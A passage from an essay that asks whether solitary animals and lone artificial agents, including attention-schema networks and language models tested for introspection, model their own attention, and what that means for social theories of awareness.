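Even the last result would not be conclusive, because a strong expectation of food on the right might pull attention back without any model once the effect of the jet wore off. Measurements at several moments after each jet would help, because a model should produce a correction while the jet was still having its effect. Researchers could then record from the brain and look for activity that followed the direction of attention when the eyes and body stayed still.

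The training would be long for such a short-lived animal. Cuttlefish might be easier to work with, since they hunt by sight, learn reversals well and will wait for a reward.

The most informative step would be to give the same animals the model-predator tests, which check whether they take account of what another animal can see or is attending to. If an octopus tracked its own attention but not that of other animals, that would be strong evidence that a brain can model attention without mindreading.

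## Other solitary animals: spiders, reptiles, bears and orangutans

Octopuses are unusual enough that a defender of social theories of awareness could treat them as a special case. That would be harder if other solitary animals, with different bodies and ancestors, had similar abilities. Researchers have tested some of these animals, mostly for clever behaviour, occasionally for something like a self-model, and rarely for feeling.

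### Spiders that choose a route in advance

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that live in Africa, Asia and Australia and prefer to hunt other spiders. A jumping spider's brain would fit on a pinhead. By current estimates, even much larger spiders have only tens of thousands of neurons, far fewer than an octopus. Yet *Portia* often takes a roundabout path to a good place to attack from.

*The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators* (Cross and Jackson, 2016) tested whether *Portia* and its relatives choose such a path before setting out. Each spider began on top of a tower surrounded by water, which these spiders avoid. It could see two boxes, one holding dead spiders and the other pieces of leaf, with a walkway leading to each. To reach the correct walkway, it had to climb down and walk away from the prey. The researchers emptied both boxes once it had left the top of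 the tower. All 15 species chose the correct walkway more often than the wrong one. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) reports that 251 spiders chose correctly and 15 chose wrongly. Each spider was tested only once and had never encountered the apparatus before, so it could not have learned the route by trial and error.

In *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, Cross and Jackson tested whether young *Portia africana* spiders take roundabout paths out of habit, even when they don't need to. A winding walkway always led to the display, and in some trials a direct causeway did too. A wall hid the display once the spider had left the tower.

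| Seen from the tower | Causeway | Headed straight for the display | Chose the walkway | Left by the exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prey | Present | 49 | 11 | 9 |
| Prey | Absent | 22 | 38 | 12 |
| Leaves | Present | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| Leaves | Absent | 4 | 0 | 21 |

The spiders' choices depended on what they had seen and on whether a direct path existed. But the spiders were far from perfect, since 22 headed straight for prey they could not reach that way. The researchers counted only spiders that had looked at the important parts of the apparatus for at least four minutes and then walked fairly directly to one place.

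The spider may not need to remember the whole route. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* quotes an earlier account in which *Portia* plans only the initial stage of a detour. Cross and Jackson likewise found that spiders that reached the start of the walkway mostly just followed it. Remembering a place to walk to is still impressive in so small a brain, but it doesn't require the spider to represent itself as having seen something there.

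*Portia* also remembers what it is hunting. In another experiment that Cross and colleagues describe, a shutter hid the prey for 90 seconds just as a spider was preparing to attack. Fewer spiders attacked if the shutter then revealed prey of a different species or colour, but turning the same prey to face another way made no detectable difference.

*Portia* counts as an animal without social dealings only if hunting isn't social. It invades other spiders' webs and plucks the silk, trying different signals and repeating those that get a useful response from the owner. If *Portia* gets this wrong, the owner may eat it. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* describes how one species waits until its larger prey is busy wrapping an insect before crossing the web. It might be tracking the prey's attention, or it might follow a rule triggered by the wrapping movements.

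This way of hunting seems to have made the spiders better at solving other problems. Cross and colleagues report a test in which a spider could try to escape a small island by leaping or swimming. The researchers used waves to help it across if it chose one method and push it back if it chose the other. Seven species that lure prey with web signals tended to repeat a method that had worked and switch from one that had failed. Two related species not known to use such signals showed no sign of learning this. With so few species, other differences could explain the result, but it suggests that dangerous and varied prey can favour flexible problem-solving without help from companions.

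### Tortoises that learn by watching

Red-footed tortoises receive no parental care after hatching. In the wild, they meet to mate, and perhaps also under fruit trees. Wilkinson, Kuenstner and colleagues nevertheless found that the tortoises can learn from one another (*Social learning in a non-social reptile (Geochelone carbonaria)*, 2010). The paper is based on Künstner's master's thesis, *Social Learning in the Red-Footed Tortoise (Geochelone carbonaria)* (2010), which gives the details.

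Künstner put a bowl of melon inside the angle of a V-shaped fence and a tortoise on the other side. To reach the melon, the tortoise had to walk along the fence, round the end and back. Four tortoises had 12 trials each without seeing this done, and none reached the bowl. Künstner then trained one of them, Wilhelmina, to go round to the right, which took six weeks and over 100 trials. Four other tortoises watched Wilhelmina before each of their own 12 trials. All four reached the bowl at least once, two of them at the first attempt. Künstner redistributed the bark on the floor between runs so that the tortoises could not follow a scent trail.

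The tortoises that had watched Wilhelmina went right, as she did, on three-quarters of their successful detours, but three of the four also went left at least once. They seem to have learned that they could get round the fence, because attraction to the place where Wilhelmina had walked would not explain the detours to the left.

Künstner then let the three remaining tortoises from the first group watch 12 demonstrations each, but none of them reached the bowl. Künstner thinks they had already learned to regard it as out of reach and lost interest. That is plausible, but with groups of four, the better learners might also have been in the second group by chance. Künstner considers this unlikely because the same animals had shown no such difference in other experiments. All eight also shared enclosures with other tortoises, so they had much more company than a wild tortoise, even if their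 ancestors did not.

Other reptiles give similar results. Bearded dragons are mostly solitary, and *Cold-blooded culture?* reports that all eight that watched another lizard open a sliding door opened it themselves. Leopard geckos follow another gecko's gaze around a barrier, according to *Gaze following in an asocial reptile (Eublepharis macularius)*. Simple learning might explain this without mindreading, as it might for other gaze following.

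Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that their result challenges the idea that learning from others is an adaptation for living in groups. Such learning may come from general abilities that an animal can apply to other animals as well as to objects. This weakens one link in the social account, because it means that some social skills can arise without a social way of life. It also makes solitary animals less useful as counterexamples to the necessity claim, because a tortoise that uses another's behaviour as information already has a little social cognition.

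### Bears and big cats

Psychologists have found a sense of number in many monkeys, apes, dolphins and birds, most of which live in groups. This sense might have evolved to help animals keep track of group members. Scientific American's *The Average Bear Is Smarter Than You Thought* describes a 2012 study in which Jennifer Vonk and Michael Beran tested this idea on a solitary species, using three American black bear siblings in an Alabama zoo. The bears touched a screen with their noses to choose between two sets of one to ten dots. One bear, Brutus, earned food for choosing the set with more dots, and the other two for choosing the set with fewer.

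More dots usually cover more of the screen, so a bear could succeed by judging area. On some trials, the researchers made the set with fewer dots cover the larger area. All three bears were less accurate on these trials but still did better than chance, so they were using number as well as area. They also found it easier to tell two dots from ten than eight from ten, as other animals do. When the dots moved, only one bear could still compare their number.

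Three siblings are a small sample, but enough to show that bears can judge number without living in groups. Their results do not show why the ability evolved. Mosquitofish have a similar number sense, so bears may have inherited theirs from a very distant common ancestor. Testing whether a bear can judge how many dots are on a screen also does not measure whether it is aware of seeing them.

*Big Cat Coalitions* summarises two studies from 2016 that conflict on whether social carnivores solve puzzles better than solitary ones. Sarah Benson-Amram and her colleagues gave a puzzle box to 39 species from nine families. Species with larger brains for their size did better, but social species did no better than solitary ones. Natalia Borrego and Michael Gaines gave a similar box to big cats and found that lions, which live in prides, explored it more and solved it more inventively than leopards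 and tigers, which live alone.

Both results could be correct. A comparison across nine families might miss an effect of social life within one of them, because the families differ in so many other ways. Comparing cats with cats removes many of those differences, but lions are only one species, and their success could be due to something else peculiar to them, or to persistence. *In what sense are dogs special?* notes that researchers who tested meerkats doubted that the animals had solved the problems through cleverness rather than persistence. The same review reports that raccoons easily pull strings to get food, a task at which dogs and cats do poorly. Raccoons are much less sociable than dogs, so in this comparison the less social animal does better.

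### Orangutans and the company they keep

Of these animals, orangutans come closest to passing a test of self-representing awareness. In the tubes task, an experimenter hides food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes while the ape watches and sometimes behind a barrier. The ape can bend down and look through the tubes before choosing. If it looks mainly when it did not see the food go in, it may be registering that it doesn't know where the food is. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports that researchers have tested all the great ape species for this kind of self-monitoring, and that the results suggest each has it to some degree.

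Sceptics offer simpler explanations. An ape that looks for food it has not seen may be following an ordinary foraging routine, an objection that *Information seeking about tool properties in great apes* discusses. Others argue that uncertainty could trigger a search, as hunger triggers eating, without the animal representing its own ignorance. *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys* suggests a stricter test. An animal that knows what it doesn't know should search in a way that suits the missing information. For example, an ape that has seen where two tools are but not how long they are should inspect their ends.

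Orangutans have some social life, so even a clear success by them would not show what an animal without society can do. Adult females on Borneo spend most of their time alone with their young, and adult males are even more solitary. But Jacobson, Ashbury and colleagues (2026), in *Maternal ranging strategies facilitate offspring social play at energetic cost*, found that mothers make an effort to give their infants playmates. They studied 31 mother–infant pairs over 15 years. Mothers were near other mothers on only about 12 per cent of the days when researchers followed them all day, and infants played together on about 6 per cent. On days with play, the mothers travelled farther and fed less, even compared with days when they met neighbours but no play occurred. They also tended to head towards the playmate's home area the day before.

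Mothers seem to gain little from these meetings, so Jacobson and colleagues infer that the infants benefit. The study shows that young orangutans meet others of their age, and that natural selection has probably favoured mothers who arrange this. It did not test whether infants that play more grow up more socially skilled.

Other "solitary" mammals also know their neighbours. Graw, Kranstauber and Manser (2019), in *Social organization of a solitary carnivore*, studied slender mongooses, which biologists had described as solitary, in the southern Kalahari. The mongooses formed groups of one to three males and up to four females, and each group shared a home range and slept in communal dens.

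### What a mirror can show

Many researchers use mirrors to test for self-awareness. In the mark test, they put a mark on a part of an animal's body that it can see only in a mirror. If the animal uses the mirror to find and touch the mark, they conclude that it recognises itself.

When researchers gave the mirror mark test to 34 captive giant pandas, none used the mirror to touch the mark on its head. At first, juveniles, subadults and adults all threatened, attacked or backed away from their reflections. The researchers concluded that the pandas took the reflection for another panda.

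*Sociality and self-awareness in animals* (Lei, 2023) reviews mirror tests in over 30 species and argues that social animals are more likely to be self-aware. Chimpanzees pass consistently, while the three completely solitary species in the review, giant pandas, sun bears and octopuses, have failed. But three species is a very small sample, and many social animals also fail. Macaques, for example, live in large groups but have mostly failed. *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror* acknowledges this but argues that they can recognise themselves. Orangutans pass, which would seem to count against Lei's hypothesis. Lei replies that the species is semi-social overall, and that males probably learn to recognise themselves while young and keep the ability as solitary adults. Jacobson and colleagues' findings make that more credible. But if being near another mother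 on about one day in eight makes a species social, few solitary mammals will be left to test the hypothesis.

Failing the mirror test tells us little about an animal that identifies others mainly by smell or touch. A reflection has no scent, so a panda looking in a mirror sees the shape of a panda without the chemical signals that pandas use to communicate. Poor eyesight cannot fully explain the failure, because *Giant pandas can discriminate the emotions of human facial pictures* cites evidence that pandas can distinguish shapes that differ only slightly. But an animal that can see fine detail may still use other senses to recognize individuals.

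Dogs also fail the mirror test, yet they spend longer sniffing their own odour when it is mixed with another smell. Male garter snakes flick their tongues at different rates for their own scent and for that of a littermate on the same diet. These results suggest that both animals can distinguish their own smell from others, though a dog might just find an altered version of a familiar smell interesting. The octopus is a clearer reason not to read too much into a failed mirror test, because the fake-arm experiment gives good evidence that it has a model of its own body even though it fails the test.

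Passing the mirror test also proves less than the name "self-awareness" implies. Lei notes that an animal may only need to sense its own movements and match them to those in the mirror, without knowing its own mental states. In the terms used here, that is a model of the body, not of attention. de Waal (2019), in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, adds that the test encourages people to divide animals into those with a self and those without, although evolution usually works by degrees.

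### The problem of ancestors

Even if better tests showed orangutans, bears and pandas to be as aware as chimpanzees, this would not refute the claim that awareness originated in social life, because these animals may have inherited their awareness from sociable ancestors. It would show only that awareness can persist in species that live alone.

*Tolerant mothers*, a study of the bush Karoo rat, cites recent comparisons which found that the ancestors of primates most likely lived in pairs, so orangutans probably descend from pair-living animals. The ancestors of the group that includes deer and cattle most likely lived in pairs too, and those of marsupials possibly did. For these groups, the findings contradict biologists' earlier assumption that solitary living was the original condition of mammals and needed no explanation. Even a solitary mammal has one close relationship, because it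 begins life with a mother that feeds it.

The ancestors that matter are those in which awareness arose, and theorists disagree about when that was. If feelings first evolved in social groups in the Cambrian, as Andrews and Miller think, every living vertebrate inherited them, so no solitary vertebrate could be a counterexample. Humphrey proposes a much later date, about 200 million years ago. This is a difficulty for him because *Modeling the origins of mammalian sociality* describes ancestral mammals as probably having no relationships beyond mating and rearing young. If so, mammals would have begun to feel when they had little social life to cope with. Humphrey could reply that caring for young was demanding enough, or point to his suggestion that warm blood gave animals a new independence.

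Tortoises avoid part of the problem because they have no parental care, but they are vertebrates and would have inherited any awareness that early vertebrates had. Spiders and cephalopods are better test cases. If Mallatt and Feinberg are right that consciousness arose separately in arthropods, vertebrates and cephalopods, spiders offer a second test outside our own lineage. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* argues that those two abilities came from a common ancestor, which octopuses would share. Both claims could be right, since an animal can have attention without having a model of that attention or feeling anything.

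Spiders have drawbacks too. *Portia africana* encounters varying numbers of its own species in the wild. The detour experiments do not establish how its distant ancestors lived, and they did not test for feeling or for a model of attention. However, *Portia* would suit a test for an attention schema. It turns its large front eyes towards whatever it is inspecting, so researchers can record much of what it attends to. It will also attempt a demanding task the first time it meets one, without the long training that an octopus would need.

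## Whether artificial agents model their own attention when working alone

The history of an artificial neural network is much easier to establish than that of a solitary animal, whose ancestors may have been sociable. Researchers can train a network from scratch in a world with no companions, predators or prey, then remove its model of attention and measure how much worse it does. Such experiments can test whether a model of attention helps an agent that works alone, and whether the agent develops one without being given it, but they cannot show that a network feels anything.

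### A ball, a spotlight and a map

Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, trained an agent to play a simple game of catch. The agent sees a grid of 10 by 10 pixels. A ball, shown as a single black pixel, appears at a random place in the top row and falls one row at each time step. It moves diagonally until it is above its randomly chosen landing place, then drops straight down. The agent must have a paddle three pixels wide under the ball by the tenth step.

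The agent's vision is very noisy. At each step, every pixel without the ball has a 50 per cent chance of turning black, except in the bottom row, which shows the paddle, and in a 3-by-3-pixel square that serves as a spotlight of attention. The ball stands out clearly when it is inside the spotlight. The spotlight starts on the ball, much as a sudden flash captures a person's attention. After that, the agent has to move the spotlight, one pixel at a time in any of eight directions.

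A second grid of the same size, the agent's attention schema, shows only where the spotlight is. It does not show the ball or indicate that the spotlight removes noise. The agent has to learn how its commands move the spotlight and why keeping the ball inside it helps.

The agent gained half a point for each step with the ball in the spotlight and lost half a point for each step without it. It then gained two points for a catch or lost two for a miss. A perfect game was worth seven points, five for tracking and two for the catch. The agent began with random connections and learned from 150,000 games. Wilterson and Graziano repeated the training five times from different random starts and got very similar results.

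With the map, the agent's tracking score rose to about 3.5 out of 5 and its catching score to about 0.8 out of 2. Both scores fell sharply when the researchers switched off the map in a trained agent, but any system is likely to do badly without an input it has learned to rely on. Agents trained without the map from the start are a better comparison, and they reached a tracking score of only about 0.4.

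Wilterson and Graziano argue that these agents had the information they needed, because the visual grid already shows where the spotlight is, as the one patch without noise. But picking out a clean patch among random pixels may be hard for a small network, and they accept that a more powerful network or longer training might have made the map unnecessary.

The agent was also handicapped because its memory held what it had seen at earlier steps but not the commands it had given. Many nervous systems keep copies of their movement commands, and an agent that did the same could have kept better track of its spotlight. So the experiment shows that a ready-made description of attention can greatly help an agent with no social life, but it doesn't show that an animal would need one as much.

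Wilterson and Graziano ask whether their agent is conscious and answer "yes and no." Besides the ball and the paddle, the agent has information about something that moves, can be directed and makes the ball visible. They regard this as a simple version of the information that leads people to believe they are aware. Readers who agree with Thorat and Chopra that a useful model of attention does not yet explain awareness will take the result to be only about control.

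### An agent with a spare display

The researchers supplied the map in that experiment, so the experiment could not show whether an agent would develop an attention schema by itself. In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) replaced the map with a spare display, a grid containing a black square that the agent could move separately from the spotlight. The agent earned no points for keeping the square and the spotlight together.

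To make learning easier, the researchers let the spotlight and the square move only straight down or diagonally down. They also used a larger network and a newer learning method, and removed the agent's memory of earlier steps. The table shows average scores with 50 per cent noise.

| Agent | Tracking (maximum 4) | Catching (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with the spare display | 3.74 | 1.73 |
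| Same agent, with the square moving at random | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Same agent, with no display | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Trained without a display | −0.39 | −0.84 |
| Trained with an exact map of the spotlight | 3.73 | 1.77 |

Moving the square at random is a fairer test than removing the display, because the agent had never encountered an empty display. The agent evidently relied on how it moved the square. The score for the agent trained without a display is less certain, because that agent was still learning when the researchers stopped training it.

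Piefke and colleagues then tested whether the square carried information about attention. They trained a separate network to work out the spotlight's position from the spare display alone. With 64 possible positions, guessing would be right 1.6 per cent of the time. The network was right 61 per cent of the time when the agent moved the square, and 40 per cent when the square moved at random. Even random movement was informative because the square and the spotlight started in the same place and both moved down one row at each step. The agent's learning therefore accounts only for the rise from 40 to 61 per cent.

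The square did not follow the spotlight exactly, but it added to the information in the noisy picture. A network that saw only the picture located the spotlight 60 per cent of the time, and one that also saw the spare display located it 81 per cent of the time. An exact map did not significantly improve the agent's performance in the game, so a rough indication was enough. Piefke and colleagues suggest that if awareness draws on an attention schema, people too may be aware of only part of what their attention is doing.

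The display was most useful at an intermediate noise level of 50 per cent. At the highest level, every pixel outside the spotlight was black, so the spotlight was obvious. The agent then needed only 222 rounds of training, compared with 5,797 at 50 per cent noise, and random movement of the square hardly affected its score. A model of attention is therefore most useful when an agent can't easily observe where its attention is. By the same reasoning, an animal that shifts its attention only by turning its eyes might manage with information about its eye position. It would need a schema more if it could shift its attention without moving its eyes.

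Piefke and colleagues conclude that an attention schema can emerge through learning, but their agent did not have to invent a way to represent a position. The display already contained a square of the right size in the right place, and the square could make the same three movements as the spotlight. The agent learned to steer this square usefully. Piefke and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and propose giving future agents a resource without such a structure.

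The result is also harder to interpret because the agent had no memory. The square was one of the few places where the agent could leave information for the next step, so it may have served partly as a substitute for memory. Piefke and colleagues accept that an agent with a memory or a larger network might depend less on the display.

In both experiments the agent earned points for tracking as well as for catching, but a hunting octopus gets food only if it catches the crab. Piefke and colleagues found in preliminary tests that an agent could learn from the catching reward alone, but far more slowly. Its catching score was only about 1.25 after 80,000 rounds. A solitary hunter could therefore learn to control its attention without a separate reward for it, but an animal has much less time to practise, so it would have to inherit much of the mechanism.

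### Networks that judge and predict one another

*Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024) reports nearly the opposite result for a different kind of network, the transformer, which is the design behind most modern language models. A transformer processing a picture divides it into patches and calculates how much each patch should influence every other. This strengthens some signals and weakens others, so it counts as attention in the sense used here, although brains do it very differently.

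Some of the networks had an attention schema. These networks learned to predict their own attention and could switch parts of it off. Each network first worked alone, sorting pictures into two kinds, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. The researchers found no significant difference between networks with and without a schema, either on the first pair of objects or after retraining on a different pair.

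The researchers then recorded the attention of one network, the sender, while it sorted pictures. They trained another network, the receiver, to tell whether a recording was genuine or scrambled, which it could get right half the time by guessing.

| | Receiver with a schema | Receiver without a schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with a schema | 81% correct | 71% correct |
| Sender without a schema | 55% correct | 53% correct |

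A schema made a network somewhat better at judging another network's attention, but it made the network's own attention much easier for others to judge. Farrell and colleagues connect this to earlier work by Premakumar and colleagues, in which networks that learned to predict their own internal activity became simpler. A network simple enough to predict itself may also be easier for others to predict. However, the schema also set some attention weights to zero, which may have made the pattern easier to distinguish from a scrambled one, whether or not self-prediction had simplified the network.

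In a last experiment, two networks coloured the same picture. On each turn they shared a reward R, which depended on the number of newly coloured pixels (n) and the number that both networks had coloured on that turn (m):

R = 0.5n / (1 + 1.7m)

Neither network had access to its partner's next choice, so each had to predict it. The average reward was 2.04 when both had a schema, 1.91 when one did and 1.76 when neither did. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema gradually coloured more pixels, while its partner continued to colour few. Farrell and colleagues infer that the network with the schema had become easier to predict, so the other could colour more pixels with little risk of overlap.

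Being easier to understand would be of little use to an octopus. Farrell and colleagues note that it is probably a disadvantage in competition, and an octopus gains nothing by becoming more predictable to a seal. It would benefit from judging a predator's attention better, but the improvement in judging attention was the smaller of the two effects.

Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, had already tested attention schemas in teams. In one task, the agents had to avoid moving "ghosts", and in another they cleaned a maze together. The researchers compared five ways of connecting attention to a module that might control it. The agents did best when the module learned to predict attention and could block parts of it, but Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary and the advantage marginal. No agent worked alone, so the schema may have helped the agents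 coordinate or only helped each one notice ghosts.

*Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness* (Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues, 2026) cites all four studies as evidence that attention schemas improve cooperation. This is wrong for the two ball-catching experiments, because each agent played alone.

### How the results can be reconciled

Differences between the tasks could explain why a schema helped a lone agent catch a ball but not sort pictures. In the catching game, the agent has to steer its attention from one step to the next and can easily lose track of it. In the sorting task, the whole picture is available at once and the network calculates its attention anew for each picture. There is little to keep track of, so even a good model of attention may not help much.

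Wilterson and Graziano's map supplied the position of the spotlight, which the agent would otherwise have had to work out from a noisy picture. By contrast, Farrell and colleagues' networks had to predict attention that they were already calculating, which could make their attention more orderly but gave them no new information about the picture.

A different kind of schema might still help with sorting pictures. In *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025) added a module to transformers that worked alone on pictures or text. The module matches the transformer's attention to entries in a limited set of codes, reconstructs the attention from those codes and adds the result to the original. Transformers with the module learned faster and were more accurate on various picture-sorting tasks. In one test, a transformer had to judge either whether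 three clusters of dots formed an equilateral triangle or whether most of them were in the upper half of the picture. Accuracy rose from 79 per cent without the module to 97 per cent with it.

The results with text were weaker. Saxena and colleagues added the module to the last layer of a small pretrained language model. On one test, accuracy rose from 58.7 to 62.4 per cent. On another, the correlation between the model's scores and the correct ones rose only from 0.864 to 0.865, which could easily be chance.

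This is some evidence that a lone network can benefit from modelling its attention. However, the transformers used for comparison had no extra module, so the gains might have come from additional computing capacity, or from compressing attention into a few patterns, rather than from anything that counts as a self-model. The module also reconstructs only current attention, whereas Wilterson and Graziano's map follows attention over time.

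Farrell and colleagues' results also bear on whether animals first modelled their own attention or that of others. Their networks learned to predict their own attention while working alone, and only later learned to judge the attention of other networks. When the sender had an attention schema, receivers with one were about ten percentage points more accurate than receivers without. So a model an agent develops for itself can later help it deal with others. Graziano now proposes that evolution followed the same order.

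Agents might do just as well by learning to model others' attention first and their own second. To test this, researchers could train agents to predict where other agents will move their spotlights, then have each one track a falling ball alone without a map. If these agents learned faster than agents without that training, they may have turned their model of others' attention into a model of their own. The result would show whether the social route is workable, but not whether it happened in evolution.

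These agents don't refute the claim that awareness requires social cognition, because nobody has shown that any of them is aware. But the solo experiments weaken one argument for a social origin of awareness, which is that a model of attention would have been useless to a creature without companions.

### Robots that work out their own shape

Robots have learned models of their own bodies without interacting with other agents. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that moved its joints, measured how its body tilted, and searched for a model of its structure that fit the measurements. It then used the model to work out how to walk. After the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised the model and found a different gait.

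The robot's model of its body, like an octopus's model of its arms, is useful without companions but is not an attention schema. The robot's designers also programmed it to search for such a model, so self-modelling did not arise on its own in the robot, just as it did not in Piefke and colleagues' agent.

### Why language models are a poor solitary case

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. Developers usually then train it to answer questions as a helpful assistant. A copy of the model can work for hours on a program or a proof without interacting with anyone, which may make it seem like a solitary mind much cleverer than an octopus.

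But even an agent that works alone has been trained on social material. People constantly write about what they and others notice, want, believe and feel, and a model has to learn these patterns to predict their words. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that the training text includes demonstrations of introspection, which give a model "a playbook for *acting* like introspective agents", whether or not it is one. Further training adds another social influence by shaping how the model presents itself in conversation.

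A language model therefore resembles a solitary animal descended from social ones. If it represents its own states, it may have learned to do so from human descriptions of minds, so this would not show that self-models can develop without social life. The absence of a self-model would also be hard to interpret, because transformers differ from brains in many ways.

A language model's statements about itself are weak evidence. Unlike an octopus, a model can produce a sentence saying that it is aware of a crab, but it may do so only because people often write similar sentences. Researchers have to test whether the statement depends on what is happening inside the model.

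### Whether language models detect changes inside themselves

Lindsey, who works at Claude's developer, Anthropic, tested this by altering a model's internal activity. In one example, he recorded the activity while the model read text in capital letters and subtracted the activity produced by a comparison text, which left a pattern associated with capitals. He then added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

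The most capable models Lindsey tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, noticed and correctly named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time when he injected it at the best strength and place. They sometimes reported it before they had written anything from which they could have inferred it. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed, and that they may have made up other details, such as descriptions of how the thought felt. He does not claim that they have subjective experience.

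Another of his experiments bears more directly on the control of attention. He asked models to write a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and the internal pattern for that word became stronger than usual. When he told them *not* to think about the word, the pattern was weaker but still above its usual level. An instruction can therefore strengthen a pattern unrelated to the sentence. This is a kind of control, but the experiment does not show that the models keep track of what they are strengthening.

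Later studies suggest that noticing an injection requires less self-knowledge than it seems to. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models can detect that something is wrong without reliably identifying what it is. Their guesses tend to be common, concrete things, such as an apple. Detecting that something is wrong is much simpler than modeling attention, which would require representing what the attention is on.

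Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's processing of one sentence out of nine and asked it which one. One model, before any training as an assistant, answered correctly in 89.6 per cent of trials, compared with 11 per cent expected from guessing. But a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity was right 99.1 per cent of the time. The same kind of classifier was right 37.2 per cent of the time even when the network's connections were still random.

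A disturbance evidently leaves traces that spread through the network and are easy to detect. A model could learn to report such a trace without being able to inspect the rest of its processing. The model's accuracy also depended heavily on where the disturbance entered, falling to 37.7 per cent when Rubin and colleagues introduced it a few layers later.

Models seem to need further training before they can report whether a disturbance has occurred. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that one model without this training reported an injected thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. Another model became able to tell the difference when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. This is consistent with Rubin and colleagues' result, because a model can pick the most disturbed sentence without deciding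 whether any disturbance occurred.

The subject of the paired answers mattered little. The ability still appeared to some extent when Macar and colleagues left out any one subject or trained on only one. The models therefore did not need practice in talking about minds during this stage. But they had already read a vast amount about minds, so the result is not evidence about systems without that background.

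Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that calculate attention, help produce these reports, but the reports are not about the model's attention. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, examined three families of models and found one small group of heads that influences whether the model reports a change and another that helps select the position it reports.

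Low scores can be as misleading as high ones, because developers often train models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues suppressed the internal signal associated with refusing requests, one model's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a model a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, and its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, with only 0.6 per cent more false alarms.

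In that experiment, the model contained a clear internal signal of the injection even when it answered that it had noticed nothing. The document changed its reports far more than one would expect if they simply reflected an internal state. Because a few pages of human argument can change the evidence this much, a language model is a poor substitute for an octopus.

Other researchers have tried to set stricter standards that separate self-knowledge from guesses an outsider could make. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to how they will behave, but that success on one task does not readily carry over to others. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, compares a model's report with the guesses of a copy given only the visible text. The report counts only if it contains more information about an internal change than the copy could infer.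 Ferrara describes this as a claim about information flow, not about consciousness or self-awareness.

None of these experiments tests for an attention schema. A suitable test would shift a model's attention without changing the text, then check whether the model could both report and correct the shift. Normandale and colleagues similarly propose finding an internal variable that seems to represent the model's attention, altering it, and checking whether both the model's priorities and its reports change as expected. They cite a 2026 study by Pepper and colleagues as evidence that large models can already monitor and adjust their attention during tasks.

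Even a convincing result would not settle the dispute over social origins. Running the same test on an agent that had learned only from a physical task and never encountered language would be more informative. It could not describe its attention, but it could show that it had tracked a shift in its attention if it corrected for that shift, as in the test proposed for octopuses.

### Self-models in assessments of AI consciousness

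Recent assessments of whether AI systems are conscious treat a self-model as one piece of evidence among many. An influential list that Patrick Butlin and colleagues published in 2023 includes a predictive model of attention that helps control attention. Normandale and colleagues think such a model is a good target for tests because researchers can inspect and alter a network's attention directly, but they do not claim that having one is enough for felt experience.

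*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) combines 13 views of what consciousness, in the sense of felt experience, depends on. Experts estimate how likely a system is to have each of more than 200 indicators, which provide evidence about 20 broader features. Self-modelling is one of these features, and how much it counts depends on the view. It requires a system to represent its own abilities and states and use this information to predict and regulate its behaviour, so an attention schema alone would meet only a small part of the requirement.

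Shiller and colleagues conclude that the evidence is against the language models of 2024 being conscious, but not decisively. They find much stronger evidence against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, and strong evidence for it in chickens. The result for language models is already dated, because developers have since released far more capable ones.

In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) explain why experts can agree about what a system does and still disagree about whether it is conscious. One of them, Chris Frith, argued in 2011 that the function of consciousness is fundamentally social. They sort theories by what each treats as most important: behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the organisation of a living body, or the body's relationship with its surroundings. Their estimates of the probability that current language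 models are conscious run from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions. They warn that this spread shows how much the assumptions matter and is not an established range for that probability.

Evidence of a self-model therefore matters less to someone who thinks consciousness requires a living body, and who will give it little weight, than to someone who thinks the right computation is enough. Even for the second person, it matters what the model represents. The ball-catching agent's map represents a position on a grid, and only a theory like Graziano's gives a reason to see that as the beginnings of awareness.
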